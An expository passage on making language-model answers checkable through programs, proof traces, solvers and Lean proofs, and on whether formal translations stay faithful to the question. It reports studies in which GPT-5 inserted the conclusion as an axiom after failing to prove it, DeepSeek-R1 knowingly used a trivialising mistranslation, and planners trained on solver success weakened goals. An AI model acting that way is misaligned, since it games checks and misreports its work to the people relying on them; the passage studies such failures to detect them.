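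The three other models in the comparison scored 0 with the solver on at least six of the nine sets of questions, including most of the maths. Arakelyan and colleagues attribute this to programs that didn't run. But the same models wrote Prolog that ran at least half the time, so the zeros probably have more to do with the format that Lyu and colleagues' method required than with programs in general. Current models write much better code, which should remove most such errors, but concepts such as the taste of aloe vera will still be hard to define.

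FLARE scores higher, but without the guarantee that the answer is the program's output. The model answers with the question, the plan, the code and the simulated run in its context, and it can depart from the code at any point. It seems to do so often. Arakelyan and colleagues ran the Prolog programs, and on average only 47% of those that executed gave the right answer, well below FLARE's accuracy on most of the question sets. The model may therefore have reached many correct answers by departing from its program.

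They also looked for dead code by checking which relations in the program never appeared in the simulated run. The share of unused relations was 4.1% when the final answer was correct and 7.7% when it was wrong. Because the model wrote the run itself, these figures measure which relations it mentioned, and a real interpreter might have used different lines.

One of FLARE's programs shows that a query on such questions can succeed without sound reasoning. Asked whether Reiki, a form of energy healing, can be stored in a bottle, the model first wrote as facts that Reiki is spiritual energy and that it is channelled through touch. It then wrote a rule that storage is feasible if both are true. The final query also requires a third fact in the program, that storing Reiki in a bottle is not a common practice. Run by hand, the query succeeds, and it fails if any of the three facts is deleted, so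 every line passes the erasure test. Yet nothing in the program connects touch with bottles, and the answer depends on bottling Reiki being uncommon, which, if anything, suggests that it can't be done.

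## Answers backed by a proof

The Reiki query succeeded because it followed from the facts and the rule that the model had written down. The fault was in those assumptions. A proof trace first lists its assumptions, called premises, and then its inference steps, each of which cites the earlier lines it follows from. A checker can test every step, but it accepts the premises without testing them.

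A proof trace for Dana's question, with an extra line from the shop's delivery terms, might look like this:

```
1. Orders over $50 ship free to mainland addresses.   premise
2. Dana orders three shirts.                          premise
3. Each shirt costs $18.                              premise
4. Dana's order goes to a mainland address.           premise
5. Mainland orders arrive within three working days.  premise
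6. The order comes to $54.                            from 2 and 3
7. The order is over $50.                             from 6
8. Dana's order ships free.                           from 1, 4 and 7
```

No step uses premise 5. Line 6 also relies on multiplication, which the trace doesn't list. A person will accept that without comment, but a formal checker has to do the calculation, so how much a passed check is worth depends on the checker.

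### Proofs in ordinary language

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about small invented worlds and prove its answers. In one world, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The model can therefore prove in three steps that Charlie is quiet.

One version of ProofWriter writes the answer and the whole proof in a single pass. The answer comes first in its output, so it can't depend on the proof written after it. The other version works step by step:

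1. The model reads all the facts and rules and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with the lines it used.
2. A program adds the conclusion to the facts and runs the model again.
3. When the model finds nothing more to conclude, it writes "None".
4. The program looks for the question's statement, or its opposite, among the conclusions and assembles the proof from the steps that led there.

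Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on problems that needed up to three steps in a row and tested them on longer ones. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the valid proofs. These results are for the setting in which the right answer can also be "unknown":

| Steps needed | Single pass: answers correct | Single pass: proofs correct | Step by step: answers correct | Step by step: proofs correct |
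|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 98.8% | 86.4% |

At five steps, the single-pass model usually gave the correct answer, but its proof was usually wrong. Tafjord and colleagues also had the model check whether each step's conclusion followed from the lines named in that step. Only 16.4% of the five-step proofs were correct and also passed this check. Because the same model generated and checked the proofs, passing is evidence of consistency more than of validity.

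Tafjord and colleagues call the step-by-step proofs faithful because the model performed each step. That seems right for the order of the steps, since the program takes the answer from their conclusions. Within a step, however, the model receives every fact and rule and generates its own account of which ones it used, which could be wrong in the same way as a citation.

Invented worlds with fixed sentence patterns are much easier than real text. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, had trained annotators write proofs for 1,840 school science questions, at about 20 minutes per question. Each step only has to be one that a person would normally accept. Their model, EntailmentWriter, writes a proof as a line of text:

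```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

The `sent` labels refer to sentences supplied to the model, `int1` is a conclusion the model wrote, and `hypot` is the statement to prove. *RLET* (2022) reports that 35.3% of EntailmentWriter's proofs were entirely correct when the model received only the relevant sentences, and 25.6% when 15–20 irrelevant ones were mixed in. The share fell to 2.9% when the sentences came from a search of a large collection. The model is old, and these figures are somewhat harsh because a valid proof that differed from the annotators' would normally count as wrong.

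EntailmentWriter is also given the correct answer, because the statement it has to prove combines the question with that answer. Its proofs are therefore post-rationalizations by design. They can still be useful arguments, but they can't show how a system arrived at the answer.

Knowing the conclusion also tempts a model into bad steps. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, point out that models often invent a step that leads straight to the goal, such as "Dana orders three shirts, so her order ships free". Their system, NLProofS, adds a second model, the verifier, which reads only the premises and conclusion of one step and scores the step's validity from 0 to 1. The score of a line *u*, derived in step *s* from lines v₁ to v_l, is:

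score(u) = min(score(s), score(v₁), …, score(v_l))

Premises score 1. If the verifier gave the three steps of Dana's proof 0.98, 0.97 and 0.70, the proof would score 0.70, the score of its weakest step. During its search, NLProofS averages the verifier's score for each step with the proof-writing model's confidence, and looks for the proof with the highest overall score by this rule.

With irrelevant sentences mixed in, NLProofS produced correct proofs 33.3% of the time, up from the previous best of 27.7%. It picked the right supporting sentences 58.8% of the time, up from 46.1%. On a simpler, ProofWriter-style dataset, the method failed completely without its verifier. The verifier is a classifier trained on valid steps written by people and faulty ones generated automatically. A high score from it means only that it rated every step as likely to be valid, and it may miss kinds of error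 that weren't in its training data.

### Inferring only from chosen premises

Some earlier systems dealt with invented steps by hiding the goal from the model while it wrote each conclusion. But Yang and colleagues found that the model then produces many valid steps that don't help prove the goal.

*Selection-Inference*, published in 2022 by Antonia Creswell, Murray Shanahan and Irina Higgins, divides the work into two stages to avoid both problems. The selection stage reads the question and all the facts, then chooses a few of the facts. The inference stage receives only those facts, not the question, and writes a conclusion from them. The system adds that conclusion to the facts and repeats the process. For Dana, the selection stage might choose lines 2 and 3, and the inference stage would write "The order comes to $54" without having received the question about shipping. On a set of ten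 logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model used this way outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model prompted in the ordinary way.

At each step, the inference stage can read only the selected lines, whereas the ProofWriter model lists the lines it used but could have read others. As with rationale spans, the inference stage can still draw on its parametric memory, and the selection stage can choose facts to suit an answer. Restricting the premises also doesn't guarantee that a step is valid. Given lines 2 and 3, the inference stage might write "The order comes to $44", and nothing in the design would reject it, although a separate verifier like the one in NLProofS could.

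### Solvers and proof checkers

A formal proof removes the need to judge whether a step sounds convincing, because fixed rules decide whether it follows. The premises then have to be in a formal language. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. A language model translates the problem into formulas. For example, the rule that a bulb glows when it is part of a complete circuit becomes `Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True)`.
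2. A solver works out the answer from the formulas. The system has four solvers for different kinds of problem. One of them, Prover9, reports whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises.
3. Either a set of rules or a language model turns the solver's output back into ordinary language.

If the solver returns an error, the language model receives the error message and revises its formulas. This repairs formulas that the solver can't process, but not those that run and have the wrong meaning, because they produce no error. Across five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM improved on direct answers by an average of 39.2% and on chain of thought by 18.4%.

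LINC, which Theo Olausson and colleagues published later in 2023, also sends its translations to Prover9. It translates each problem several times and takes the most common answer. On ProofWriter, a 15.5-billion-parameter model using LINC scored 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4 with chain of thought.

Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the formulas are correct. That condition is stricter than necessary because, as with a program, the result comes from the formulas even when they translate the problem badly. The third stage matters more for faithfulness because a language model that interprets the solver's output there could depart from it.

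A solver is a complicated program that has to find the answer, and whoever relies on the answer has to trust it. A proof checker has the easier job of reading a finished proof and testing each step. The best-known example is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Dana's proof could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem ships_free (shirts price : Nat) (mainland free : Prop)
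    (p1 : shirts * price > 50 ∧ mainland → free)
    (p2 : shirts = 3)
    (p3 : price = 18)
    (p4 : mainland) : free := by
  have s1 : shirts * price > 50 := by simp [p2, p3]
  exact p1 ⟨s1, p4⟩
```

The lines marked `p1` to `p4` are the first four premises, and `free` after the last colon is the statement to prove. The line marked `s1` derives from `p2` and `p3` that the order is over $50. The last line applies the shop's rule. Lean expands these short instructions into a full formal proof, and the kernel accepts it only if every step follows. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it looks.

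The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, links to two reports from August 2026 on kernel bugs and notes that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, one of which comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent. A single command now checks a proof with all of them, so a false proof would have to get past several separately written programs.

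The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may be designed to exploit the system, and recommends its strictest checking tool for them. It also warns that Lean can verify the proof of a statement, but not that the statement is the one its writer intended.

### Removing a premise

Erasing a premise raises two separate questions: whether the written proof still works, and whether any other proof would. Suppose Dana's premises also include these two:

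- A: Dana's receipt shows $0 for delivery.
- B: An order ships free if its receipt shows $0 for delivery.

| Premises available | Removed | Does the written proof still work? | Does the conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 (delivery time) | yes | yes |
| 1–5 | 3 (price) | no | no |
| 1–5 | 1 (shop's rule) | no | no |
| 1–5, A and B | 3 | no | yes |
| 1–5, A and B | 3 and A | no | no |

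The first question is easy to answer by deleting `p3` from the Lean version, which makes the line that refers to it fail. But this shows only that the written proof needed the premise, much as deleting `shirts = 3` stopped the program in the previous section.

The usual way to settle the second question is to describe a situation in which the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. Without premise 3, for example, the shirts could cost $10 each. The order would then come to $30, the rule wouldn't apply, and the shop could charge for delivery without contradicting premises 1, 2, 4 or 5. A failed search for another proof doesn't settle the question, because the search may have missed one.

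Logicians call a set of premises minimal if the conclusion follows from it but stops following when any one premise is removed. Writing ⊢ for "is enough to prove" and ⊬ for "is not enough to prove", a set *M* is minimal for a conclusion *c* if:

M ⊢ c, and M \ {m} ⊬ c for every premise *m* in *M*

A program can find such a set by checking the premises one at a time and discarding each one if the conclusion still follows without it. The result may depend on the order. Starting from all seven premises, a program that checks premise 1 first will end up with A and B, while one that checks A first will end up with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both sets are minimal, although the second is twice as large.

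A minimal set makes a good explanation because every premise in it passes the erasure test once the premises outside it are removed. When all the premises are present, erasing one blocks the conclusion only if that premise belongs to every minimal set. No premise does in the receipt example, so the conclusion still follows after removing any one of the seven. Such redundancy is not unusual. Tafjord and colleagues mention that some of their questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs, even though the worlds are tiny.

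Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which are statements accepted without proof. If a model enters its premises as axioms, the list shows which of them the proof uses, but not which ones the theorem needs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which two releases of Lean print different lists. The theorem is the same in both, but the newer release lists an extra axiom because it finds a different proof of a supporting fact.

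### When the answer survives without its premise

Suppose someone deletes the price from Dana's question and the model still answers that she doesn't pay. The correct answer is now "it depends." In the version without the receipt, there is no other proof for the model to find. It may have assumed a typical shirt price from memory. Or it may never have used the price, in which case the proof it gave for the original question was a post-rationalization.

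Asking for a new proof can help separate these cases. If the new proof contains "Each shirt costs $20", the model has supplied a premise of its own. Changing the price premise is again more informative than deleting it. At $10 per shirt, the order comes to $30, so the shop's rule no longer gives Dana free delivery. A model that still answers "no" is either ignoring the price or getting the arithmetic wrong. Deleting premise 5 is a suitable control because it should make no difference.

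The right answer after an erasure also depends on how the system treats missing information. Tafjord and colleagues test two conventions. Under one, a statement that can't be proved or disproved is unknown. Under the other, anything that can't be proved is false, so erasing the price would turn "ships free" into "doesn't ship free". The Python program in the previous section implicitly used the second convention. Its last line answered "yes" whenever the rule didn't apply, although the shop never said that it charges for shipping on other orders.

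A solver uses only the formulas it is given, so it cannot fill in a missing premise from memory. If its answer stays the same without the premise, either the remaining formulas allow another proof or the language model put the premise back during translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, observed something close to the latter with GPT-5. They gave it 303 logic problems, some of which had conclusions that the premises neither proved nor disproved. GPT-5 first translated each problem into Lean, then had to prove the conclusion or its negation from that translation. It was not supposed to change the translation, but it could still read the original text.

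GPT-5 added an axiom at the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these additions. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, and Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises didn't include. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to find a proof. DeepSeek-R1, tested in the same way, added an axiom only once, though its translations had other faults. A program can catch added axioms by comparing Lean's list of axioms with the original translation.

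Both models were more careful when they translated and proved in one pass and could choose their own answer. They labelled the conclusion uncertain in 27–43% of cases, and 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. The tendency to fill a gap therefore seems to depend on how the system divides the task as well as on the model.

ProofWriter can also look for the missing premise directly. Tafjord and colleagues trained it to read facts and rules that don't prove a given statement, and to list every fact that would complete a proof on its own. It produced exactly the right list for about 94% of problems. They suggest making a model's unstated knowledge explicit by finding the missing fact, adding it to the premises and writing out the whole proof. In Dana's case, though, any price of $17 or more would complete the proof, so a fact that completes it isn't necessarily the one the model relied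 on.

### Checked proofs in 2026

Kim and colleagues report that in 2024, researchers who asked models such as GPT-4 for a translation and a formal proof in one pass succeeded only 10–15% of the time. In their own tests, Lean accepted 87–99% of the files that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote in one pass.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

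Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Xena blogger ran out of memory checking the files on a personal machine, then succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

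Claude has also proved properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and concern 239 small test programs that call the libraries. Each proof rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. A library could still crash when another program calls it in a way that the test programs don't.

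Nobody is going to read 180 million lines. A person who wants to rely on one of these results only has to read the statement and its definitions, because the checker can verify the steps. Such a proof is therefore checkable but explains little to a human reader.

A checked proof also doesn't explain how the model found the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a related point about papers that come with both a written proof and a Lean proof. An AI system that translates a written proof succeeds when Lean accepts the output, and it can change the argument to get there. They report that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If so, Lean's acceptance supports the formal statement but not the written argument. Both proofs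 can also leave out the guesses and failed attempts that came before them.

This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem or a crash-proof library, where people want to know whether the statement is true, but it matters when the proof is supposed to explain a model's answer. A model could answer from learned patterns that Dana doesn't pay for shipping, then write the Lean proof above, and the kernel would accept it. Logic-LM could give her the same answer with the same premises, but its answer would come from the solver, so changing the price in the formulas could change the answer. Neither the kernel nor someone who sees only the proof can distinguish the two cases. Training a model to write prose that agrees with a proof checker leaves the same uncertainty. To find out whether the answer depended on the proof, someone has to know how the system produced the answer, or change a premise and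 run the whole system again.

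## When the program or proof does not match the question

An interpreter or proof checker receives only the formalization, never the question behind it, so a mistranslated question can still pass. Suppose Dana orders two shirts instead of three. Her order comes to $36, and the shop's rule doesn't give her free shipping. But a model that writes "or" (`∨`) where the rule means "and" can prove in Lean that her order ships free:

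```
theorem ships_free (shirts price : Nat) (mainland free : Prop)
    (p1 : shirts * price > 50 ∨ mainland → free)
    (p2 : shirts = 2)
    (p3 : price = 18)
    (p4 : mainland) : free := by
  exact p1 (Or.inr p4)
```

Lean accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the two premises it uses, the altered rule and the mainland address. A model could also translate the rule correctly but add its own premise, `(p5 : free)`. The whole proof is then `exact p5`, which Lean accepts regardless of the number of shirts.

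### How translations go wrong

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors into four categories. The examples here apply them to Dana's question.

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, entity or order of arguments | "Over $50 or mainland" for "over $50 and mainland" |
| Fabrication | An invented premise, or the conclusion used as a premise | "Dana's order ships free" |
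| Omission | A missing premise or a dropped condition | "Orders over $50 ship free", without "to mainland addresses" |
| Contradiction | Premises that can't all be true, from which anything follows | "The address is mainland" and "the address is not mainland" |

They looked for these errors in the Lean code from the previous section's experiment, in which GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on 203 problems from the FOLIO benchmark and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. They wanted to know whether the models game the task, which they define as making a translation error, intentional or not, that allows a proof a faithful translation would not have allowed.

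Kim and colleagues tried three versions of the task in which the models translated and proved in one pass. In the first, the model chose its own answer. In the second, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. They found no systematic gaming in any version, because a model that couldn't prove the given answer usually reported failure.

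Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 wrong answers that came with accepted proofs and rated the translation faithful in 95. This suggests that the benchmark's wording or label was often at fault, or that the judge missed some errors. The judge rated 17 of 49 translations unfaithful with the hint and 12 of 75 without it, so the hint may have had some effect.

Splitting the work into two stages increased the number of accepted proofs of wrong answers from 25 to 127 for GPT-5 and from 27 to 111 for DeepSeek-R1, out of 909 attempts each. GPT-5 often added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Another 12 of its additions contradicted the existing premises, and 13 had no basis in the text or in common knowledge.

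DeepSeek-R1 made its errors earlier, in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that winning the most medals in the host city means winning the most at the games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but used it anyway. Its answer matched the benchmark's, and the judge missed the mistranslation.

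GPT-5 answered "uncertain" in that case, even though Lean had accepted its proof. A prose summary of a solver's result is also unchecked unless a program generates it from that result.

The judge also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors, and false alarms over equivalent formulas with different wording. Their search started from wrong answers, proofs of both a claim and its negation, and axioms that changed between stages. A mistranslation that leads to the right answer shows none of these signs. They also sampled some correct answers, but the finding of no systematic gaming covers only what these methods could detect.

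### Plans for an easier problem

A planning program works from a formal description of the objects, the possible actions and the goal, often written in a language called PDDL. If someone wants block A on block B and block B on block C, a language model writing the description might include only the first condition in the goal. The planner then returns a plan that is valid for that goal but may not put block B on block C.

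Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They count a task as solved if the planner finds a plan for the model's description. It is a faithful success if the description also preserves the goal, objects and actions of the original task. From these they calculate:

gap = share of tasks solved − share solved faithfully

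drift = unfaithful solutions / all solutions

The table averages results over four kinds of planning problem.

| Method | Solved | Solved faithfully | Gap (points) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, repairing its description from the planner's errors | 54.3% | 43.0% | 11.3 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the same kind of repair | 49.8% | 37.5% | 12.3 | 24.7% |
| Training only on whether the planner succeeds | 39.8% | 25.6% | 14.2 | 35.7% |
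| Zhang, Mao and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 | 6.4% |

More than a third of the solutions were unfaithful after training on the planner's success alone. The most common fault was a weakened goal, as in the block example. An easier problem earns the same reward as the right one, so this training does not penalize weakening the goal.

The method in the last row trains one model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to write the description, predict whether the planner will succeed, and repair descriptions that fail. Without the prediction task, drift rose to 33.3%. Why prediction helps so much isn't obvious, since it too is trained on the planner's results and not on faithfulness. Zhang, Mao and colleagues suggest that sharing most of the network between the tasks leaves the model fewer shortcuts for raising its reward when it writes descriptions, but their mathematical argument relies on simplifying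 assumptions.

Researchers could measure drift because the benchmark supplies a correct formal version of every task, but someone with a new request has no such version to compare against.

### Results from newer models

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two judge models found it faithful. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by a GPT-5.2 agent with access to search and Lean's error messages, but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures were real translation errors.

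Giving the agent access to error messages raised the share of its translations that Lean accepted by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, used no tools and did much better. Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, passed 83.3% of the statements for each model. A review of the 54 rejected translations found only four real errors, so most of these rejections came from the judge or from defective textbook statements. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, and nobody reviewed the translations that had passed, so the true error rate could be higher. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, translation errors on standard mathematics seem to have become much less common.

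A capable model can also be unfaithful by fixing a mistake that it should have preserved. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof named the right roots, −1 and 1, but said that −1 was the double root, when the double root is actually 1. The model corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Someone relying on Lean's check would conclude that the original argument was sound.

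Experts judged *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps but on 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In one kind of case, a student left out a transpose and so multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't process such a product, so the repair loop corrected it, despite instructions to preserve students' errors.

### Translating back into words

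One remedy is to turn the formula back into a sentence. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate this in four steps:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into words, without access to the original rule.
3. It translates those words into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

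They tested 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas matched for 45–67% of the rules at first, and for 79–86% after the models repaired the steps they thought had failed. One of the researchers then judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a detail wrong, as did three of the 11 that failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that formulas that pass are usually right, and that many that fail are right too.

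The check uses the original sentence only to produce the first formula, then tests whether that formula stays the same when translated into words and back. Suppose the model drops the mainland condition from Dana's rule. The formula translates to "Orders over $50 ship free", which translates back to the same formula, so the check passes despite the missing condition.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) made single deliberate changes to correct formulas, such as reversing an implication or removing a negation. On one dataset, a round trip with a small model accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. Comparing the reconstructed sentence with the original would expose the missing mainland condition, provided the translation back into words is accurate.

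### Comparing independent translations

Equivalent translations of the same question may all share a mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example in which a program must return the last position where a list of numbers decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 translations by Qwen3.6-Flash, the most common version appeared eight times and wrongly also allowed −1 when the list does decrease. The correct version appeared five times, so a vote would choose the wrong one.

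One solution is to have the model write each specification in two specially built formal languages. Both can express the right answer, but they divide it into different pieces, so the model can't reuse the same structure. A specification is accepted only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another.

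Clark and Katz get an independent translation without using a language model. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. In a test on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error, their method classified every pair correctly. The best of the small language models used as judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones.

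They built those sentences themselves, and the grammar covers ordinary English less well. When they required the grammar to confirm every premise before a solver could answer, every answer the system gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three standard datasets. The grammar also allows readings that few people would intend. For example, it could accept a formula that means "No orders are free" for the sentence "Some orders are not free".

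Two translations of a sentence can disagree and both be correct if the sentence is ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one, and those readings need different formulas. The user has to choose which reading is meant.

### Proving the claim and its negation

A system can also try to prove both a claim and its negation. If both proofs succeed from the same premises, those premises contradict each other. If the model translates the question separately for each attempt, both proofs may succeed because the translations differ.

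This check can catch a model that adds whatever premise it needs. For Dana's two shirts, it might add "her order ships free" for one proof and "her order does not ship free" for the other. But the check misses the version with "or", because that version proves that the order ships free and can't prove the opposite, as a correct translation would for an order that does qualify.

Kim and colleagues ran this check in their one-pass tests. Both proofs succeeded for 7–11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and instructions. But eight FOLIO problems were faulty, including one that stated both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Without these eight, the count fell to 0–4, so on this benchmark the check found more faulty problems than bad translations.

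### Altering a fact

If a formula matches the question, it should still give the right answer when the facts change. Here are the results for a correct translation of Dana's rule and three faulty ones:

| Order | Correct translation | "Or" for "and" | Mainland condition dropped | Conclusion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shirts, mainland | free | free | free | free |
| 2 shirts, mainland | not shown to be free | free | not shown to be free | free |
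| 3 shirts, island | not shown to be free | free | free | free |
| 2 shirts, island | not shown to be free | not shown to be free | not shown to be free | free |

All four versions give the same answer for Dana's original order, so checking that answer does not reveal the errors. Changing the address to an island exposes all three errors, but changing the number of shirts does not expose the dropped condition. The tester therefore needs to vary every condition in the rule and know the right answer each time.

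*HyperLogic* describes how to generate such tests automatically. A program produces situations that the formulas allow, puts them into words, and passes them to an independent checker, which looks for a sentence in the original text that rules them out. If the translation had left out the shop's rule entirely, one such situation would be a $54 mainland order that is charged for shipping, which the text forbids.

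However, this procedure finds only formulas that allow too much. The three faulty translations above allow too little, because they make shipping free on orders where the shop doesn't promise that. To find those errors, the tester has to start from a situation that the text allows, such as an island order with a shipping charge, and check that the formulas allow it too.

### Reading only the statement

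A person who trusts the proof checker can skip the proof and compare the formal statement with the question. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) comes with about 3,700 lines of Lean. A referee can read just two short files, which contain 16 theorem statements and seven definitions, because a tool called the Lean comparator confirms that the proofs establish exactly those statements and use only Lean's standard axioms.

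*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) makes the same axiom check a condition of success. Lean's list of axioms doesn't include premises written into the theorem, such as `p5` in Dana's example, so the reader has to find those in the statement.

Even a short formal statement can be hard to check against the original, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. *Beyond Compilation* includes a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks almost identical. But Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

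Reviewers checked 69 translations that the GPT-5.2 judge had rejected, and any two reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time about whether a translation was faithful. A majority approved a translation that had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false.

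## What checkable explanations cost in accuracy and fluency

Checking a formal statement takes effort, and readers have less reason to do it if the format also makes the model's answers worse. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of quality is unavoidable.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that a model people can understand doesn't have to be less accurate than an opaque one. For tables with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age and number of past arrests, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a large opaque model. She also reasoned that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Language models are a harder case because text has no such columns.

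The opposing view is that every constraint discards information. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in concept bottleneck models, which convert an input into scores for a fixed list of concepts and answer from those scores alone. Any relevant information that isn't on the list is lost. Later designs let other information through a side channel, which recovers accuracy but weakens the link between the explanation and the answer.

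The argument has an exact form. Write *z* for everything the first stage reads, *x* for the explanation and *y\** for the right answer, and let I measure how much one of them reveals about another. In any bottleneck:

I(x; y\*) ≤ I(z; y\*)

The best possible answer from the explanation therefore can't be more accurate than the best possible one from the full input. The two are equally accurate if the explanation keeps everything that matters, and removing Dana's name from her question loses nothing that does. Real models also fall well short of the best possible answer, so we can't tell from this limit how much accuracy they lose. GPT-4o, for example, did up to 4% better on long texts when it answered only from evidence it had recited, and Codex did better when an interpreter ran its programs than when it reasoned in prose.

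An experiment could measure the constraint's effect on accuracy and fluency by training one base model with and without it, using the same amount of computation, and comparing the answers. Results for the earlier formats already suggest that the effect depends on the task. FRESH's F1 scores were 0.01 to 0.09 below those of models that read the full text, and running programs helped GPT-3.5 with dates but left it near chance on the sports questions.

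### One base model, with and without the constraint

Liu, Zhang and colleagues came close to this experiment in a retrieval study where the model lists its documents before it reasons. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer in several formats, the fullest of which has a plan, a list of documents, the reasoning and the answer. The model earned rewards for the right format, documents and answer, all checked by programs. In some runs it also earned a reward when a larger model rated its reasoning as consistent and supported by the documents. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference on three sets of questions that require several facts.

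| Output, after training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMHQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50.0% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| Reasoning and answer | 46.2% | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| Full format | 51.5% | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| Full format, with the judge's reward | 53.1% | 64.1% | 78.2% |

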